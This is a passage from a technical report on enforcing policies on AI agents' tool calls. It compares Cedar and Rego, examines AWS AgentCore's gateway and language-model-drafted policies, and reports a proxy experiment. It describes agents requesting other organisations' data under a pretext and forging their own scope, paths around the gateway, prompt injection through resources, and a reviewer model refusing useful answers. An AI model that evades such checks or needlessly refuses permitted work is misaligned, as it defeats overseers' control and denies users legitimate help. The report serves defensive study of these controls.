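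Two policies can also be reasonable separately but conflict when combined. For example, a permit allows refunds under $100 for Gold customers, and a forbid blocks refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. The forbid covers every refund the permit allows, so the permit has no effect.

The last example is an edit that is easy to misread. The old policy permits a bulk discount on at least 50 items unless the order includes a limited-edition product. The new one permits it unless the order includes such a product *and* has more than 200 items. The extra condition looks stricter, but it narrows an exception, so the permit covers more orders. If q is the quantity and L means that the order includes a limited-edition product, the rules are:

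- Old: q ≥ 50 and not L
- New: q ≥ 50 and (not L or q ≤ 200)

The new rule allows limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 items, which the old rule refused. AWS gives an order of 73 items as an example. The analysis marks the discount action as "more permissive" and the refund action, whose rule did not change, as "equivalent". A reviewer could use this result without working through the logic.

When someone creates or edits a policy directly, AgentCore analyses it together with all the policies already in the engine, as AWS's *Policy create and update* explains. Developers can set AgentCore to reject a policy on any finding or, with `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`, to create it regardless (AWS, *class PolicyValidationMode*). AWS also offers a language model that drafts policies from plain English, and the drafts go through the same kind of analysis.

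### Hiding tools from the agent

When an agent requests its list of tools, the gateway has the user's identity but not the arguments of any future call. It uses partial evaluation, filling in the known parts of each policy and simplifying the rest. If no arguments could lead to a permit, the gateway leaves the tool off the list.

Under the shop's refund policy, a warehouse worker's agent would not see the refund tool, because the role condition is false for any amount. A support worker's agent would see it, because the policy would allow some amounts. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* confirms that a policy may still deny a particular call to a listed tool, such as a refund of $5,000.

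An agent could still try to call a hidden tool if it found the tool's name in an old conversation or an attacker's message. The gateway would refuse the call because it checks every call, whether the tool is hidden or visible. AWS therefore overstates the benefit of filtering when it argues that this removes a whole class of risk because an agent can't try to call a tool it doesn't know exists. Filtering is still useful, since it saves the agent from futile attempts and gives an attacker less information.

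### Cedar and Rego compared

Most of the published comparisons come from companies with an interest in the result. Most of the people who wrote the 2024 paper on Cedar (Cutler et al.) worked at AWS at the time, and several others had worked there earlier. Styra created OPA and sells products built on it. AWS paid the security firm Trail of Bits to assess Cedar, Rego and a third language, OpenFGA. Teleport funded a later benchmark and included its own policy engine in it.

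Cutler and colleagues timed Cedar and Rego on three sample applications and found Cedar 42.8 to 80.8 times faster. In a file-sharing application with 50 users, 50 groups, 50 documents and 50 folders, the median decision took 5 microseconds in Cedar and 676 in Rego. But all three applications rely on nested groups or folders, which Cedar handles with a built-in operation and the Rego policies had to search on every request. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that Rego would scale much better if the application worked out the memberships beforehand. The versions they tested are also old. For agents the difference hardly matters, because both engines typically return a decision in under a millisecond, while a language model usually takes seconds to produce a call.

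**Expressiveness.** Both sides agree that Rego can express more. Styra's *Comparing OPA/Rego to AWS Cedar and Google Zanzibar* lists what Cedar lacks: going through a list item by item, user-defined helper rules, arbitrary JSON as input, and decisions other than permit or forbid. Some of these gaps affect agents. Cedar can't apply the $200 limit to each refund in a batch, as Rego's `every` can, so the developer would have to redesign the tool to take one refund per call. Cedar also has no equivalent of the AI SDK's "requires-approval" decision. Rules about shell commands or web addresses are harder to write in Cedar because it has only simple wildcards, not regular expressions.

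In *OPA vs Cedar (Amazon Verified Permissions)*, also published by Styra, Egan adds that a policy language does not enforce anything by itself. Organisations also need ways to distribute, run and audit their policies, and OPA provides many of these on any cloud. AgentCore now provides them for agents that use Cedar, but only to AWS customers.

**Analysability.** Cutler and colleagues call Rego's extra power "a blessing but also a curse". Policy writers choose how allow and deny rules combine, so later readers have to work out each writer's convention. An exact tool for comparing policies would also be difficult to build, because Rego extends Datalog, and no program can decide for every pair of Datalog programs whether they are equivalent. Simple Rego policies, such as a limit on one number, may still be analysable, but Cedar allows exact analysis across the whole language.

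**Correctness of the engine.** The Cedar team wrote a model of the language in Lean, in which a computer checks proofs. They proved, among other things, that Cedar always refuses a request when a forbid policy applies and never allows one unless a permit policy applies. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team found four bugs in the validator while writing the proofs and 21 more in various parts of Cedar through automated testing. Because the proofs cover only the model, the team also runs random inputs through both the model and the real engine and compares the results.

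**Security tests.** Trail of Bits listed general threats to systems that use policy languages, then assessed how well each language handled them. A forum post, *Comparative Assessment via Threat Model*, calls this an unusual way to compare tools. The assessment included no tests, so the security firm Doyensec turned the idea into an automated benchmark, with funding from Teleport.

Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines* lists results for 27 test cases. Rego passed 7 and failed 18, while Cedar passed 17 and failed 4. The remaining cases did not apply. Teleport's own engine had the same totals as Cedar.

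These totals are weak evidence. Seven of the Rego results and nine of the Cedar results are predictions, and Cedar avoids some tests because it lacks the functions they concern, such as regular expressions. Oddly, Rego failed a speed test with 1,000 sets but passed it with 10,000 and 100,000, which suggests that something other than data size caused the failure. Teleport discourages using the benchmark to compare engines and says that nobody optimised the engines for it.

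In the benchmark's error-handling cases, Rego failed a test of whether a deny rule still works after a runtime error, and Cedar is predicted in the benchmark to fail it too. Rego also failed the test on negating undefined values, which Cedar passed. Cedar failed the test on arithmetic overflow and missing entities, which Rego passed. These results fit how the languages work. An error can stop a deny rule from taking effect in either language, but Cedar's validator catches more of the causes in advance.

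For limits on single tool calls, Cedar is probably the safer choice, because Cedar's restrictions matter little there and its analysis catches mistakes that tests would miss. Rego is better suited to rules that need to inspect lists or return more than yes or no.

### Traffic the gateway does not check

AWS describes the gateway as a checkpoint that "the LLM can't circumvent". This is fair for calls that reach the gateway while the policy engine is in `ENFORCE` mode. The engine allows or denies each of these calls, and the model cannot edit the policies or use persuasion to change how the engine applies them. In `LOG_ONLY` mode, the engine only records what it would have decided.

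AWS states that policy enforcement applies to tool traffic "routed through the Gateway". An agent with a shell and an open network connection can contact a service directly, and if it also holds a credential for a payment service, it can issue a refund without going through the gateway. The operator has to prevent this by restricting the agent's network access and keeping the tools' credentials out of its reach.

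Cedar policies also leave a gap inside the gateway, because AWS applies them only to tools. MCP servers can also offer resources, such as files or records for an agent to read, and prompts, which are ready-made instructions. The gateway always allows requests for both. If a developer offers customer files as MCP resources instead of through a lookup tool, no Cedar policy can restrict who reads them. Text in those files could carry a prompt injection.

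Cedar's results on the shop's six test actions are close to Rego's. The gateway stops the $5,000 refund. It can keep the agent from opening another customer's file only if a lookup tool serves the files and the token has a claim naming the customer whose complaint the agent is handling. An ordinary employee's token has no such claim, so the shop would have to issue a token for each complaint. Like OPA, the gateway misses uploads from the sandbox, shell commands and probably requests that exploit a flaw in a permitted tool. Plain Cedar also misses a series of small refunds, but AWS has since added Dogwood, a Cedar-compatible language whose rules can depend on earlier calls.

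### Consistent policies that are still wrong

Cedar Analysis compares policies with each other or with general patterns, such as "permits everything", but it does not check them against what the organisation intended. For example, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states a requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less", but the policy below it requires `context.input.amount < 500`, so a refund of exactly $500 fails. The analysis would not find this error because the policy is valid and contains no contradiction. The policy would also permit a refund of minus $450, if the tool accepts one.

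The same policy restricts refunds to a user whose `username` is "John". Cedar's security guidance advises against identifying people this way, because a new employee may later receive the same username and inherit the old permissions. The analysis wouldn't flag this either, because it has no information about whether a username will be reassigned.

An author can also write the intended rule as a second policy, for example "only support staff may issue refunds, and never above $500", and use the analysis to check that the real policies allow nothing beyond it. This would catch a later edit that raised the limit by accident, but it would miss the error if the author wrote $5,000 in both places.

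## Policies written by language models

Most organisations keep their rules as prose, in handbooks, contracts and system prompts. To enforce those rules with an engine, they must translate them into a policy language, and they increasingly use language models to do this. AgentCore, for example, lets customers draft policies in plain English. Four studies from 2026 measured the results, one for Rego and three for Cedar. Strong models now almost always write code that the engine accepts, but they are much less reliable at writing code that permits exactly what the prose permits.

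### From a sentence to a policy

In one scenario used to train models in *RAISE* (Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers, 2026), finance managers may pay invoices only during business hours, and the invoices must be approved unless the request comes from the company network.

A translator first has to find a field for each term. "Finance manager" becomes a true-or-false attribute of a person, and "approved" becomes a status of the invoice. "Business hours" and "company network" become true-or-false values that the application supplies with each request. The policy therefore does not define business hours, and the application's code determines whether Saturday morning counts.

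The translator then has to decide what "unless" applies to:

```cedar
// "Unless" lifts only the need for approval
permit (principal, action == Action::"issuePayment", resource)
when {
    principal.isFinanceManager &&
    context.isBusinessHours &&
    (resource.invoice.status == "approved" ||
     context.onCorporateNetwork)
};

// "Unless" lifts both restrictions
permit (principal, action == Action::"issuePayment", resource)
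when {
    principal.isFinanceManager &&
    ((context.isBusinessHours &&
      resource.invoice.status == "approved") ||
     context.onCorporateNetwork)
};
```

Both policies are valid Cedar, and they differ only on requests from the company network outside business hours. The strict policy denies all of these requests, while the loose one lets a manager pay an unapproved invoice at midnight.

Zhou and colleagues intend the strict policy and present the loose one as a typical drafting mistake. Their full requirement rules out the loose policy because it prohibits anyone from paying outside business hours. A handbook with only the short sentence would allow either reading.

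### Which rules can become checks

Some prose rules have no formal version. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, needed a safety policy for MedAgentBench, a set of 300 simulated tasks in which an agent reads and writes patients' records. They had GPT-5.2 write 50 requirements and took 38 more from an automated hazard analysis. They judged that 57 of the 88 were real requirements on the agent's behaviour and that ordinary code could enforce 34 of those. They wrote checks by hand for 23 of the 34. Most of the other 11 needed medical knowledge that the researchers lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

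Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, gave the same policy to a model to translate into Cedar. The comments in their Cedar files count it as 56 items in eight sections, presumably because some items combine several requirements. Only 17 of the 56 have a Cedar rule. These examples show where the line falls:

| Item in the clinical policy | Cedar condition, or why there is none |
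|---|---|
| One patient per session | The patient in the call must match the first patient in the session |
| Retrieve only what is needed | A query may request at most 50 records |
| No urgent orders unless the user specified urgency | The user's messages must contain a word such as "stat" or "rush" |
| Do not paste full records verbatim | None: the rule concerns the agent's reply, which is not a tool call |
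| Do not fill in missing details | None: a dose that the model invented looks the same in the call as one that the doctor dictated |
| Do not claim unverified success | None: someone has to understand what the agent told the user |

Cedar can compare the fields of a call with fixed values or with facts that other code derived from earlier calls. It cannot interpret the meaning of text, so four sections of the policy have no Cedar rules. These sections cover how the agent presents itself, frames clinical reasoning, narrates its work and refuses misuse. Hong and colleagues found similar gaps in policies for an airline help desk and an in-car assistant, although code could enforce 59 of the 69 requirements in those policies.

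A vague rule can sometimes be replaced with a narrower one that code can enforce. Hong and colleagues give the example of an airline rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code could block the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but the tool would then stay blocked for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

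The clinical policy contains similar substitutions. Mondl and colleagues chose the limit of 50 records themselves. The urgency test searches for keywords, so a doctor who writes "this is not urgent" may well unlock urgent orders.

### A policy that blocks almost every write

Mondl and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro draft the policy. Cedar's tools rejected drafts with syntax errors, unknown fields, conflicts or rules that had no effect, and another model judged whether each draft matched the prose. For a fair comparison, they also had Claude Opus 4.7 copy further constraints from Hong and colleagues' tool server. They then replayed recorded agent runs against the finished policy.

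When the agent had ordinary tools, the Cedar policy blocked 57.7% of the standard runs and 82% of 50 runs in which a user tried to manipulate the agent. The 23 handwritten checks had flagged 23% and 62%, respectively. Mondl and colleagues attribute the difference to the Cedar policy covering more of the prose. But when the agent sent raw web requests instead, the Cedar policy blocked only 30.3% of the standard runs, while the handwritten checks had flagged 39%.

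The standard tasks contain no attempts to break the rules, yet the policy blocked 79 of the 84 standard runs with ordinary tools in which the agent tried to write to a record. A single rule forbidding all writes would have scored 100%. Mondl and colleagues did not measure whether an agent could still do its job under their policy, so the figures don't show whether the policy has good coverage or blocks too much. The agent also can't correct itself in a replay. When Hong and colleagues ran agents live with the handwritten checks, agents could read the refusal and try again, and the share of completed tasks rose from 59% to 67%.

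Judging by the published rules, at least some of the blocking is excessive. One rule blocks a "stat" (urgent) order unless the user specified urgency. Another, copied from the tool server, blocks any order whose stated priority is not "stat", so an order marked "routine" never passes. Cedar's search for contradictions would not detect this, because the two rules together still allow some orders.

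The policy forbids backdating unless the user asks for it. This item also became two different rules, one that compares calendar dates and one that requires a timestamp within an hour of the present. At 10:15, an entry timestamped 08:00 the same day passes the date rule but fails the hour rule. At 00:10, an entry timestamped 23:50 the previous evening fails the date rule but passes the hour rule. The hour rule has no exception for a user who asks for backdating, so it cancels the exception in the date rule.

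In other places the policy is too loose. It starts with a permit for everything, which undoes Cedar's default deny. Many of its rules also apply only if the request includes a record of the session. Without it, the one-patient rule has no effect, but the rule requiring the user's confirmation still blocks the write.

### Compiling, linting and testing

If a policy compiles, the engine can run it. A linter searches code for known bad practices, so a clean result means that the policy has none of those. Tests show how a policy decides particular requests. A positive test contains a request that the policy should allow, and a negative test contains one that it should refuse. Both invoice policies compile, and both would pass a positive test in which a manager pays an approved invoice at noon and a negative test in which a clerk tries to do so. Only a test with a night-time payment from the company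 network would distinguish them.

In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) tested a pipeline that turns written access rules into Rego policies, using 372 rules from a published collection. A model splits each rule into decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose. The pipeline checks these parts against the organisation's vocabulary, and the model writes Rego from them. Compiler and linter errors go back to the model for up to three rounds of correction. For the baseline, the same model, Claude, received the original sentence in a single prompt. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy counted a policy as correct if it compiled, passed the linter and passed both kinds of test.

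The pipeline produced correct policies for 50.3% of the rules and the single prompt for 15.3%. Most of that gap arises because the single prompt produced no code for 295 of the 372 rules. Someone using a single prompt would probably ask again in those cases, so the 77 rules that both methods attempted give a fairer measure of quality. The pipeline was correct for 90.9% of those and the single prompt for 74%.

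The single prompt also omitted the ownership condition from three of five rules about people's own records, whereas the pipeline included it in all five. Part of the pipeline's advantage comes from a check that searches for phrases such as "their own records" and sends the draft back if it has no matching condition. The single prompt produced an active deny rule for three of eight prohibitions, and the pipeline for seven. A policy with only `default allow := false` refuses the action when it runs alone, but it has no deny rule to override another rule that allows the action.

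The tests are weaker evidence than they appear, because the pipeline derives them from the same parts as the policy. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy warn that a model may turn "the assigned nurse" into anyone with the role of nurse. If the model drops "assigned" when it splits the sentence, the tests won't check for assignment either. Both tests then pass, because the policy admits a nurse and refuses a doctor, even though it gives every nurse in the hospital access.

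The pipeline reads the conditions in the generated rule and adds any missing fields to the positive test, so a rule with an unwanted extra condition can still pass. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to generate the tests separately from the policy so that the two are less likely to share errors.

### Comparing a draft with a reference

Cedar's solver can prove that a policy is logically equivalent to a reference policy, which is a much stronger result than passing tests. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) used this check to grade policies for 200 requirements with known correct answers. Given a requirement and a schema, the model GPT-6-Luna wrote an equivalent policy for 132 of them. With AutoCedar, a system that checks and corrects the model's drafts, it did so for 178.

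AutoCedar settles what the requirements mean before the model writes the policy. In one example, a musician shares an album online. Band members may download tracks, "the producer may also download any track", and nobody may download a track under embargo. The sentence about the producer could mean that the producer may download without being in the band, or that only a band member who is also the producer may download. The model proposes a map of how the sentences combine and restates each one as a short Cedar condition. A reviewer, who may be a person or another model, approves or rejects each piece.

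AutoCedar calculates floors and ceilings from the approved pieces. Floors are requests that the policy must allow, and ceilings limit what it may allow. The model then writes a policy, and the solver checks it against both. If a draft lacks the embargo rule, the solver finds that it would allow a producer's request to download an embargoed track. AutoCedar returns that request to the model and tells it to tighten the policy. The model has 20 attempts by default.

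The correction loop works well when the target is right. The model reached the target on all 221 tasks that came with a schema and a target, usually within three attempts and for less than five cents. But Vatsa and colleagues point out that joining the floors together would already produce a policy that passes AutoCedar's checks, so the important decisions come earlier, when the reviewer approves the pieces.

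AutoCedar finished 197 of the 200 policies, and all 197 satisfied their own floors and ceilings. Nineteen still differed from the correct policy, in every case because the solver enforced targets that were based on a misreading. In 17 of them, a floor required the policy to allow something that the correct policy refuses.

AutoCedar also did better on real requirements documents from healthcare, education and conference management. Its policies decided 268 of 316 requests correctly, compared with 109 for policies the model wrote directly. None of these experiments tested AutoCedar with human reviewers.

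### Training on the verifier's results

AutoCedar needs a target and several model calls for each policy. Zhou and colleagues, who all worked on AutoCedar too, tried to train Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to write correct policies on the first attempt. They used AutoCedar to build 5,800 scenarios, each with a requirement, a schema, a verified policy and a set of checks. They first trained the model on 4,386 verified policies.

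It then practised on 1,039 other scenarios. Whenever all eight of its attempts at a scenario failed, the training program added one of the failed checks to the prompt, with a wrongly decided request if the solver had found one, and let the model try again. The successes then trained the model to answer without the hint. The results on 375 new scenarios were:

| Model | Valid Cedar | Passes every check |
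|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 45.1% | 2.7% |
| After learning from verified policies | 99.2% | 42.9% |
| After learning from failed checks | 99.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, untrained for the task | 97.9% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, untrained for the task | 100% | 30.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the verified examples. Practice with failed checks added 15 scenarios in a single training run, and some of that gain could be chance.

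The small model's lead over the commercial models is also hard to interpret, because the same pipeline, which used GPT-5.5, produced both the training data and the checks used for grading. The small model may have learned to resolve ambiguous sentences the way that pipeline does. GPT-5.5's score fits this explanation. It often wrote invalid Cedar, but about 46% of its valid policies passed every check, compared with 34% for the newer GPT-6 Astra.

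The direction of the errors matters more for security, because users rarely complain about excessive access. GPT-6 Astra failed 35.7% of the checks for excessive access and 20.3% of the checks for excessive restriction. Claude Opus 5 failed 39.6% and 12.4%, respectively. The trained model also failed more of the checks for excessive access, but the imbalance was smaller.

Specific feedback helps a great deal. When Zhou and colleagues showed the model its failed checks and let it try once more, its success rate rose from 42.9% to 64%. When they told it only that it had failed, the rate rose to 45.3%. (These figures are for the version trained only on verified policies.)

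### Drafting without a correct answer

Outside an experiment, an organisation rarely has a correct reference policy, since if it had one, it would not need a draft. It can still derive tests, floors and ceilings from its written rules, but deriving them means interpreting the same ambiguous sentences. A draft can therefore compile, pass the linter and every test, and be provably equivalent to its target while still permitting something the organisation never meant to allow. For the invoice rule, someone with authority over payments has to decide whether managers may pay at night from the office.

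There is still a strong case for machine drafting, because writing rules by hand is slow and many rules would otherwise stay in the prompt. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, agents broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of runs when those rules appeared only in the prompt. Models can also become very consistent within one organisation. After Zhou and colleagues trained the small model on 1,024 cases from a single invented organisation, it solved 243 of 256 new ones.

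If a language model misreads a sentence when turning it into a policy, the engine repeats the mistake on every matching request, whereas an agent that misreads its prompt may get the next request right. People are also less likely to look for the mistake once the policy has passed its checks. Using another model as the judge offers limited protection if both models misread the sentence in the same way.

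Machine drafting is therefore most defensible when people review the model's interpretation of the source text instead of the finished code. AutoCedar sensibly supports this by showing each condition in plain English beside its source sentence. Reviewers should also see specific requests that two readings would treat differently, such as the midnight payment, since a finance director can judge those without knowing Cedar. Before enforcing the policy, the organisation should test it on ordinary work as well as attacks. Testing on ordinary work would have exposed the rule that refuses every order marked "routine".

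## An experiment with a policy layer between agents and business data

The refund policies in Rego and Cedar control whether a tool call may run, but not what data it returns. Redpanda's *Agentic AI needs governance it can't ignore* (2026) gives the example of a support agent that needs one board in Jira, a program for tracking tasks and bugs, but has a credential that opens all fifty. A customer has pasted an API key into a ticket. The agent passes every permission check, reads the ticket as part of its job, and repeats the key when someone asks an innocent-sounding question.

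Redpanda, a data-infrastructure company, sells a product that checks both the call and the response. Four of its employees tested a simplified version in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026). This version prevented almost all the failures they measured, but agents completed fewer of their tasks.

### From request to response

Redpanda calls the method "out-of-band policy enforcement", because the rules run where the agent can't read or change them. The prototype is a proxy between the agent and the backend, the system that holds the data. A part of the proxy called the connector translates each call into terms that rules can use, such as the operation, the records and the fields. The proxy then takes four steps:

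1. It authorises the call, refuses it, or holds it until a person approves it.
2. It narrows the request, for example by adding a condition to a query, lowering the number of records or removing a field from an update.
3. It drops forbidden records from the response.
4. It removes or masks fields in the remaining records, and searches the text for patterns such as the format of an API key.

Suppose a team lead's agent lists Jira issues. One rule keeps only the issues in the lead's projects or assigned to the lead's direct reports, and another returns only a few summary fields. The proxy has to apply the first rule before the second, because the first uses the assignee field, which the second may remove. If the agent tries to update a top-priority issue, a third rule holds the update for the on-call lead.

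The rules are written in Cedar. Since Cedar only permits or forbids, the proxy takes its other instructions from annotations, which are labels that don't affect Cedar's decision:

```cedar
@transform("allow_with_field_strip")
@field_group("delivery")
permit (principal, action == Action::"get", resource is Order);
```

This rule would let the shop's agent read only the fields of an order that are in the "delivery" group. Cedar Analysis analyzes the permit but ignores the annotations, so it can report two policies as equivalent even when they return different fields.

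Rego can express similar rules. In Open Policy Agent's *Writing Column Masking Policies*, OPA returns conditions for a database query and a list of columns to mask, and the application has to apply both. One example policy hides the description of a support ticket from everyone except administrators. Another hides it only from users with the role "reader", so a user missing from the role data can see it. The allow-unless-denied refund policy has the same weakness.

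### The owner's ceiling

Two policies apply to each call. The team responsible for the data writes an owner policy, which covers every agent that connects, and an agent's developer can add an agent policy for that agent alone. Only the owner policy can permit a call. The proxy joins the query conditions of both policies with "and", takes the lower of the two record limits, keeps only the fields that both policies allow, and follows the stricter decision on the call itself. If the owner allows 500 records, the developer can lower the limit to 100 but cannot raise it to 1,000.

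Let S be the owner policy, A the agent policy, and T the set of exchanges that the policies allow, including the calls, their arguments and the returned data. Then

T(S with A) ⊆ T(S)

An agent policy can never allow anything that the owner policy alone would not. Millstone and colleagues prove this as part of a more general result, monotonicity: once the owner policy permits a call, adding a restriction to either policy never widens the agent's access.

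The result doesn't cover new permit rules, which can widen access, or partial masks. If one mask shows the first four digits of a card number and another shows the last four, neither is stricter than the other. The result also covers only what the policies allow, not which records the agent receives. A narrower query may return a record on its first page that the broader query would have returned on its second.

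The proof relies on five assumptions:

- Every request and response passes through the proxy, and the platform identifies the agent without relying on the call's arguments.
- The rules, the description of the data and any outside facts stay fixed during the comparison, and the proxy refuses calls that no owner rule permits.
- The connector correctly joins the agent's query and the policy's conditions with "and", or refuses the call if it can't.
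- Removing a field from an update leaves the stored value unchanged.
- The backend receives nothing while a call waits for approval.

The first assumption matters because agents do exploit the ability to choose their own scope. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that took the name of a client organisation as an argument and checked it against the user's credential. In 41 trials with a plausible pretext, agents requested data outside their task 26 times. The tool served all 26 requests because the credential also covered the other organisation. Baig and colleagues then removed the argument, so that no tool call could ask for another organisation's data. In 12 of 56 trials, the agent got around this by forging the scope, which was stored in a location the agent could write to.

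The proof is also about a mathematical model, and the code could differ from that model. To check the code, Millstone and colleagues deliberately added errors to it, and their tests caught all 23 that changed the proxy's behaviour.

### Few tools declare what they return

To remove a field, the proxy has to know where that field is in the response. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, examined 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers. All the tools described their inputs, but only 234 (about 13%) declared an output format. The July 2026 version of the standard (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026) still makes this declaration optional.

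Without a declared output format, a company has to change the server or write and maintain its own description of the output. As in the refund policies, a rule that lists what to block can miss a renamed field. Redpanda's field stripping lists the fields to keep, so it removes a renamed field instead of leaking it.

Even with a declared format, a proxy can miss data, because MCP tools can return the same data both as structured fields and as text. In one of the standard's examples, a tool returns two users with their email addresses as fields, along with a sentence that repeats both addresses. A proxy that removes only the `email` fields would leave the addresses in the sentence.

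Millstone and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the connectors for their experiment by hand.

### The experiment

Millstone and colleagues tested four models on 71 tasks in mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for IT support and other internal requests. They grouped the tasks into 35 clusters of related scenarios. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, all of which were old by late 2026.

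Each model ran in three configurations: with a minimal prompt, with six data-handling rules in the prompt, and with the same six rules plus the proxy. Sonnet also ran in five others, for a total of 17 conditions. Every task ran three times in each condition, which produced 3,621 trials.

The main measure was whether a trial had a "trace failure", meaning that protected data entered the model's context, an exact protected value appeared in the agent's answer, or the agent completed a forbidden change. The logs record all three. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the agent had fulfilled the task, with GPT-5 as a second judge. A result counted as "safe and useful" if the agent did allowed work that fulfilled the task, without a trace failure or any other disclosure of a protected fact.

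| Share of trials, all four models | Minimal prompt | Rules in prompt | Rules and proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data in context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The rules in the prompt made the agents' answers much more discreet, but the agents still read nearly as much protected data.

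The fall from 57.6% to 0.2% overstates the proxy's advantage, because the main measure, context exposure, favors it. An agent often can't tell that a record contains a secret until it has read it, so no prompt could prevent most of this exposure. The proxy removes the data that the policy marks as protected, so a rate of zero largely confirms that the software and the policy work as intended. The rows for answers and forbidden changes are a fairer comparison, and they show an advantage of a few percentage points. Context exposure still matters, since a later prompt injection could make the agent send the data elsewhere.

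The proxy reduced Sonnet's trace failures whether or not the prompt included the rules, from 59.5% to 1.0% without them and from 61.9% to zero with them.

### Why the two estimates differ

The raw failure rate fell by 57.4 percentage points, but the study's planned analysis estimates a reduction of 41.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 27.7 to 54.9. The raw figure gives every trial equal weight, so a cluster of 12 tasks counts 12 times as much as a cluster of one. The planned analysis compares the same tasks with and without the proxy, averages the differences within each cluster, and gives every cluster equal weight.

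For example, suppose the proxy prevents a failure in each of the 12 tasks in one cluster and makes no difference in a one-task cluster. The raw reduction is 12 out of 13, or 92 percentage points, while averaging the two clusters' reductions gives 50 points. In the study, 23 clusters had one task and the largest had 12. The proxy reduced failures in 23 of the 34 clusters with usable data and made no difference in the other 11, so the larger clusters must have benefited more on average.

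The lower figure better indicates how the proxy would do on a new kind of task, because 12 variations of one scenario are not 12 independent pieces of evidence. Neither figure predicts the failure rate in an ordinary company, because the tasks were chosen to make the policy matter.

The result holds despite two problems with the data. Some trials had unknown outcomes, and the reduction is 33.8 points if they are all counted against the proxy and 43.1 points if they are all counted in its favor. In 116 trials, the mock backend also mishandled queries that combined the agent's conditions with the policy's, and in 65 of them this widened a filter. That violates the third assumption of the proof. Without those trials, the estimated reduction is 40.5 points.

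### An attacker that adapts

In 20 of the tasks, another model, Claude Opus 4.7, played an attacker who could rephrase its request after each reply, for up to 15 turns. It caused a trace failure in 173 of 231 completed runs with prompt rules alone (74.9%) and in 2 of 227 with the proxy (0.9%). Here too, in many of the failures without the proxy, the agent may have read protected data but not revealed it. The first judge found that 39 of 230 answers without the proxy disclosed a protected fact, compared with 3 of 226 with it.

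The attacker didn't know about the proxy and never sent malformed requests to confuse the connector. The test therefore shows that persuasion didn't get around the rules, but it provides little evidence about how the proxy would withstand a direct attack.

### The cost in usefulness

With the proxy, the share of tasks that agents fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. The policy was meant to refuse ten of the 71 tasks and hold two for approval, and the agents fulfilled none of those twelve. They make up 17% of the tasks, so they could account for nearly all of the 18-point drop. Agents fulfilled 71.7% of the 54 tasks in which the proxy was meant to alter the request or response, and 90% of the five that it was meant to leave unchanged.

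Safe and useful results were more common with the proxy because much of the work agents completed without it involved a trace failure. The gain was 21.8 points in the planned analysis (interval 9.5 to 35.2) and 19.1 points according to the second judge.

Millstone and colleagues acknowledge that five tasks are too few to measure how often the proxy would block legitimate work. A company deciding whether to use such a proxy would need that figure, because blocking legitimate work can also make a policy look effective, as with the Cedar policy for clinical records.

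The team that wrote the tasks also wrote the test policies, so the experiment shows how well the proxy enforces a suitable policy. A real data owner might forget to protect a field when writing one. Redpanda has a commercial interest in the result, but Millstone and colleagues released the code, policies and transcripts, so others can check the analysis. The study didn't test human approval because the prototype can hold a call for approval but can't send it once approved.

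Removing data doesn't always make an agent less useful. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) studied data going the other way, from agents to tools. Their software removes or generalises personal data that a tool doesn't need. On 307 calls by three models, it reduced their measure of privacy cost by 81% to 92%, and the arguments remained valid for the task in every case. Some of Redpanda's tasks, by contrast, required the data that the policy withheld.

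### Controlling records and removing fields

Millstone and colleagues also added the proxy's functions one at a time, using Sonnet with the six prompt rules. The first version could refuse or hold calls, narrow queries and drop whole records, but it returned every permitted record in full.

| Functions of the proxy | No trace failure | Task fulfilled | Safe and useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of calls and records | 46.7% | 75.1% | 21.8% |
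| Plus removal of fields | 69.4% | 70.0% | 37.6% |
| Plus masking of values and limits on updates | 88.6% | 65.7% | 51.9% |
| Plus masking of patterns in text | 100.0% | 66.2% | 63.0% |

With prompt rules alone, Sonnet avoided trace failures in 38.1% of trials, so controlling calls and records added less than nine points. Most of the remaining failures came from records the agent was allowed to read but which contained a protected note, an email address or a password. AgentCore's Cedar policies can't drop individual records from a response, so they would probably do no better on these tasks unless they refused many more calls.

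Each later step also reduced failures in the planned analysis, by 9.9, 7.8 and 11.5 points. Pattern masking made no measurable difference to the share of fulfilled tasks, presumably because it removes only the secret and leaves the rest of the text. The final 100% applies only to the secrets in this test. A password in an unusual format, or one that a customer described in words, could still get through.

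A common alternative is to have a second model review the agent's answers. Millstone and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 read each message from Sonnet and replace it if it was unsafe. The trace-failure rate was 58.6%, compared with zero for the full proxy. This measure favors the proxy, since a reviewer that sees only messages can't stop the agent from reading protected data or making a forbidden change. But fewer tasks were also fulfilled with the reviewer (58.7% against 66.2%), because it sometimes replaced useful answers with refusals. The reviewer also needed 930 extra model calls, while the proxy needed none.

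### Inference from permitted data

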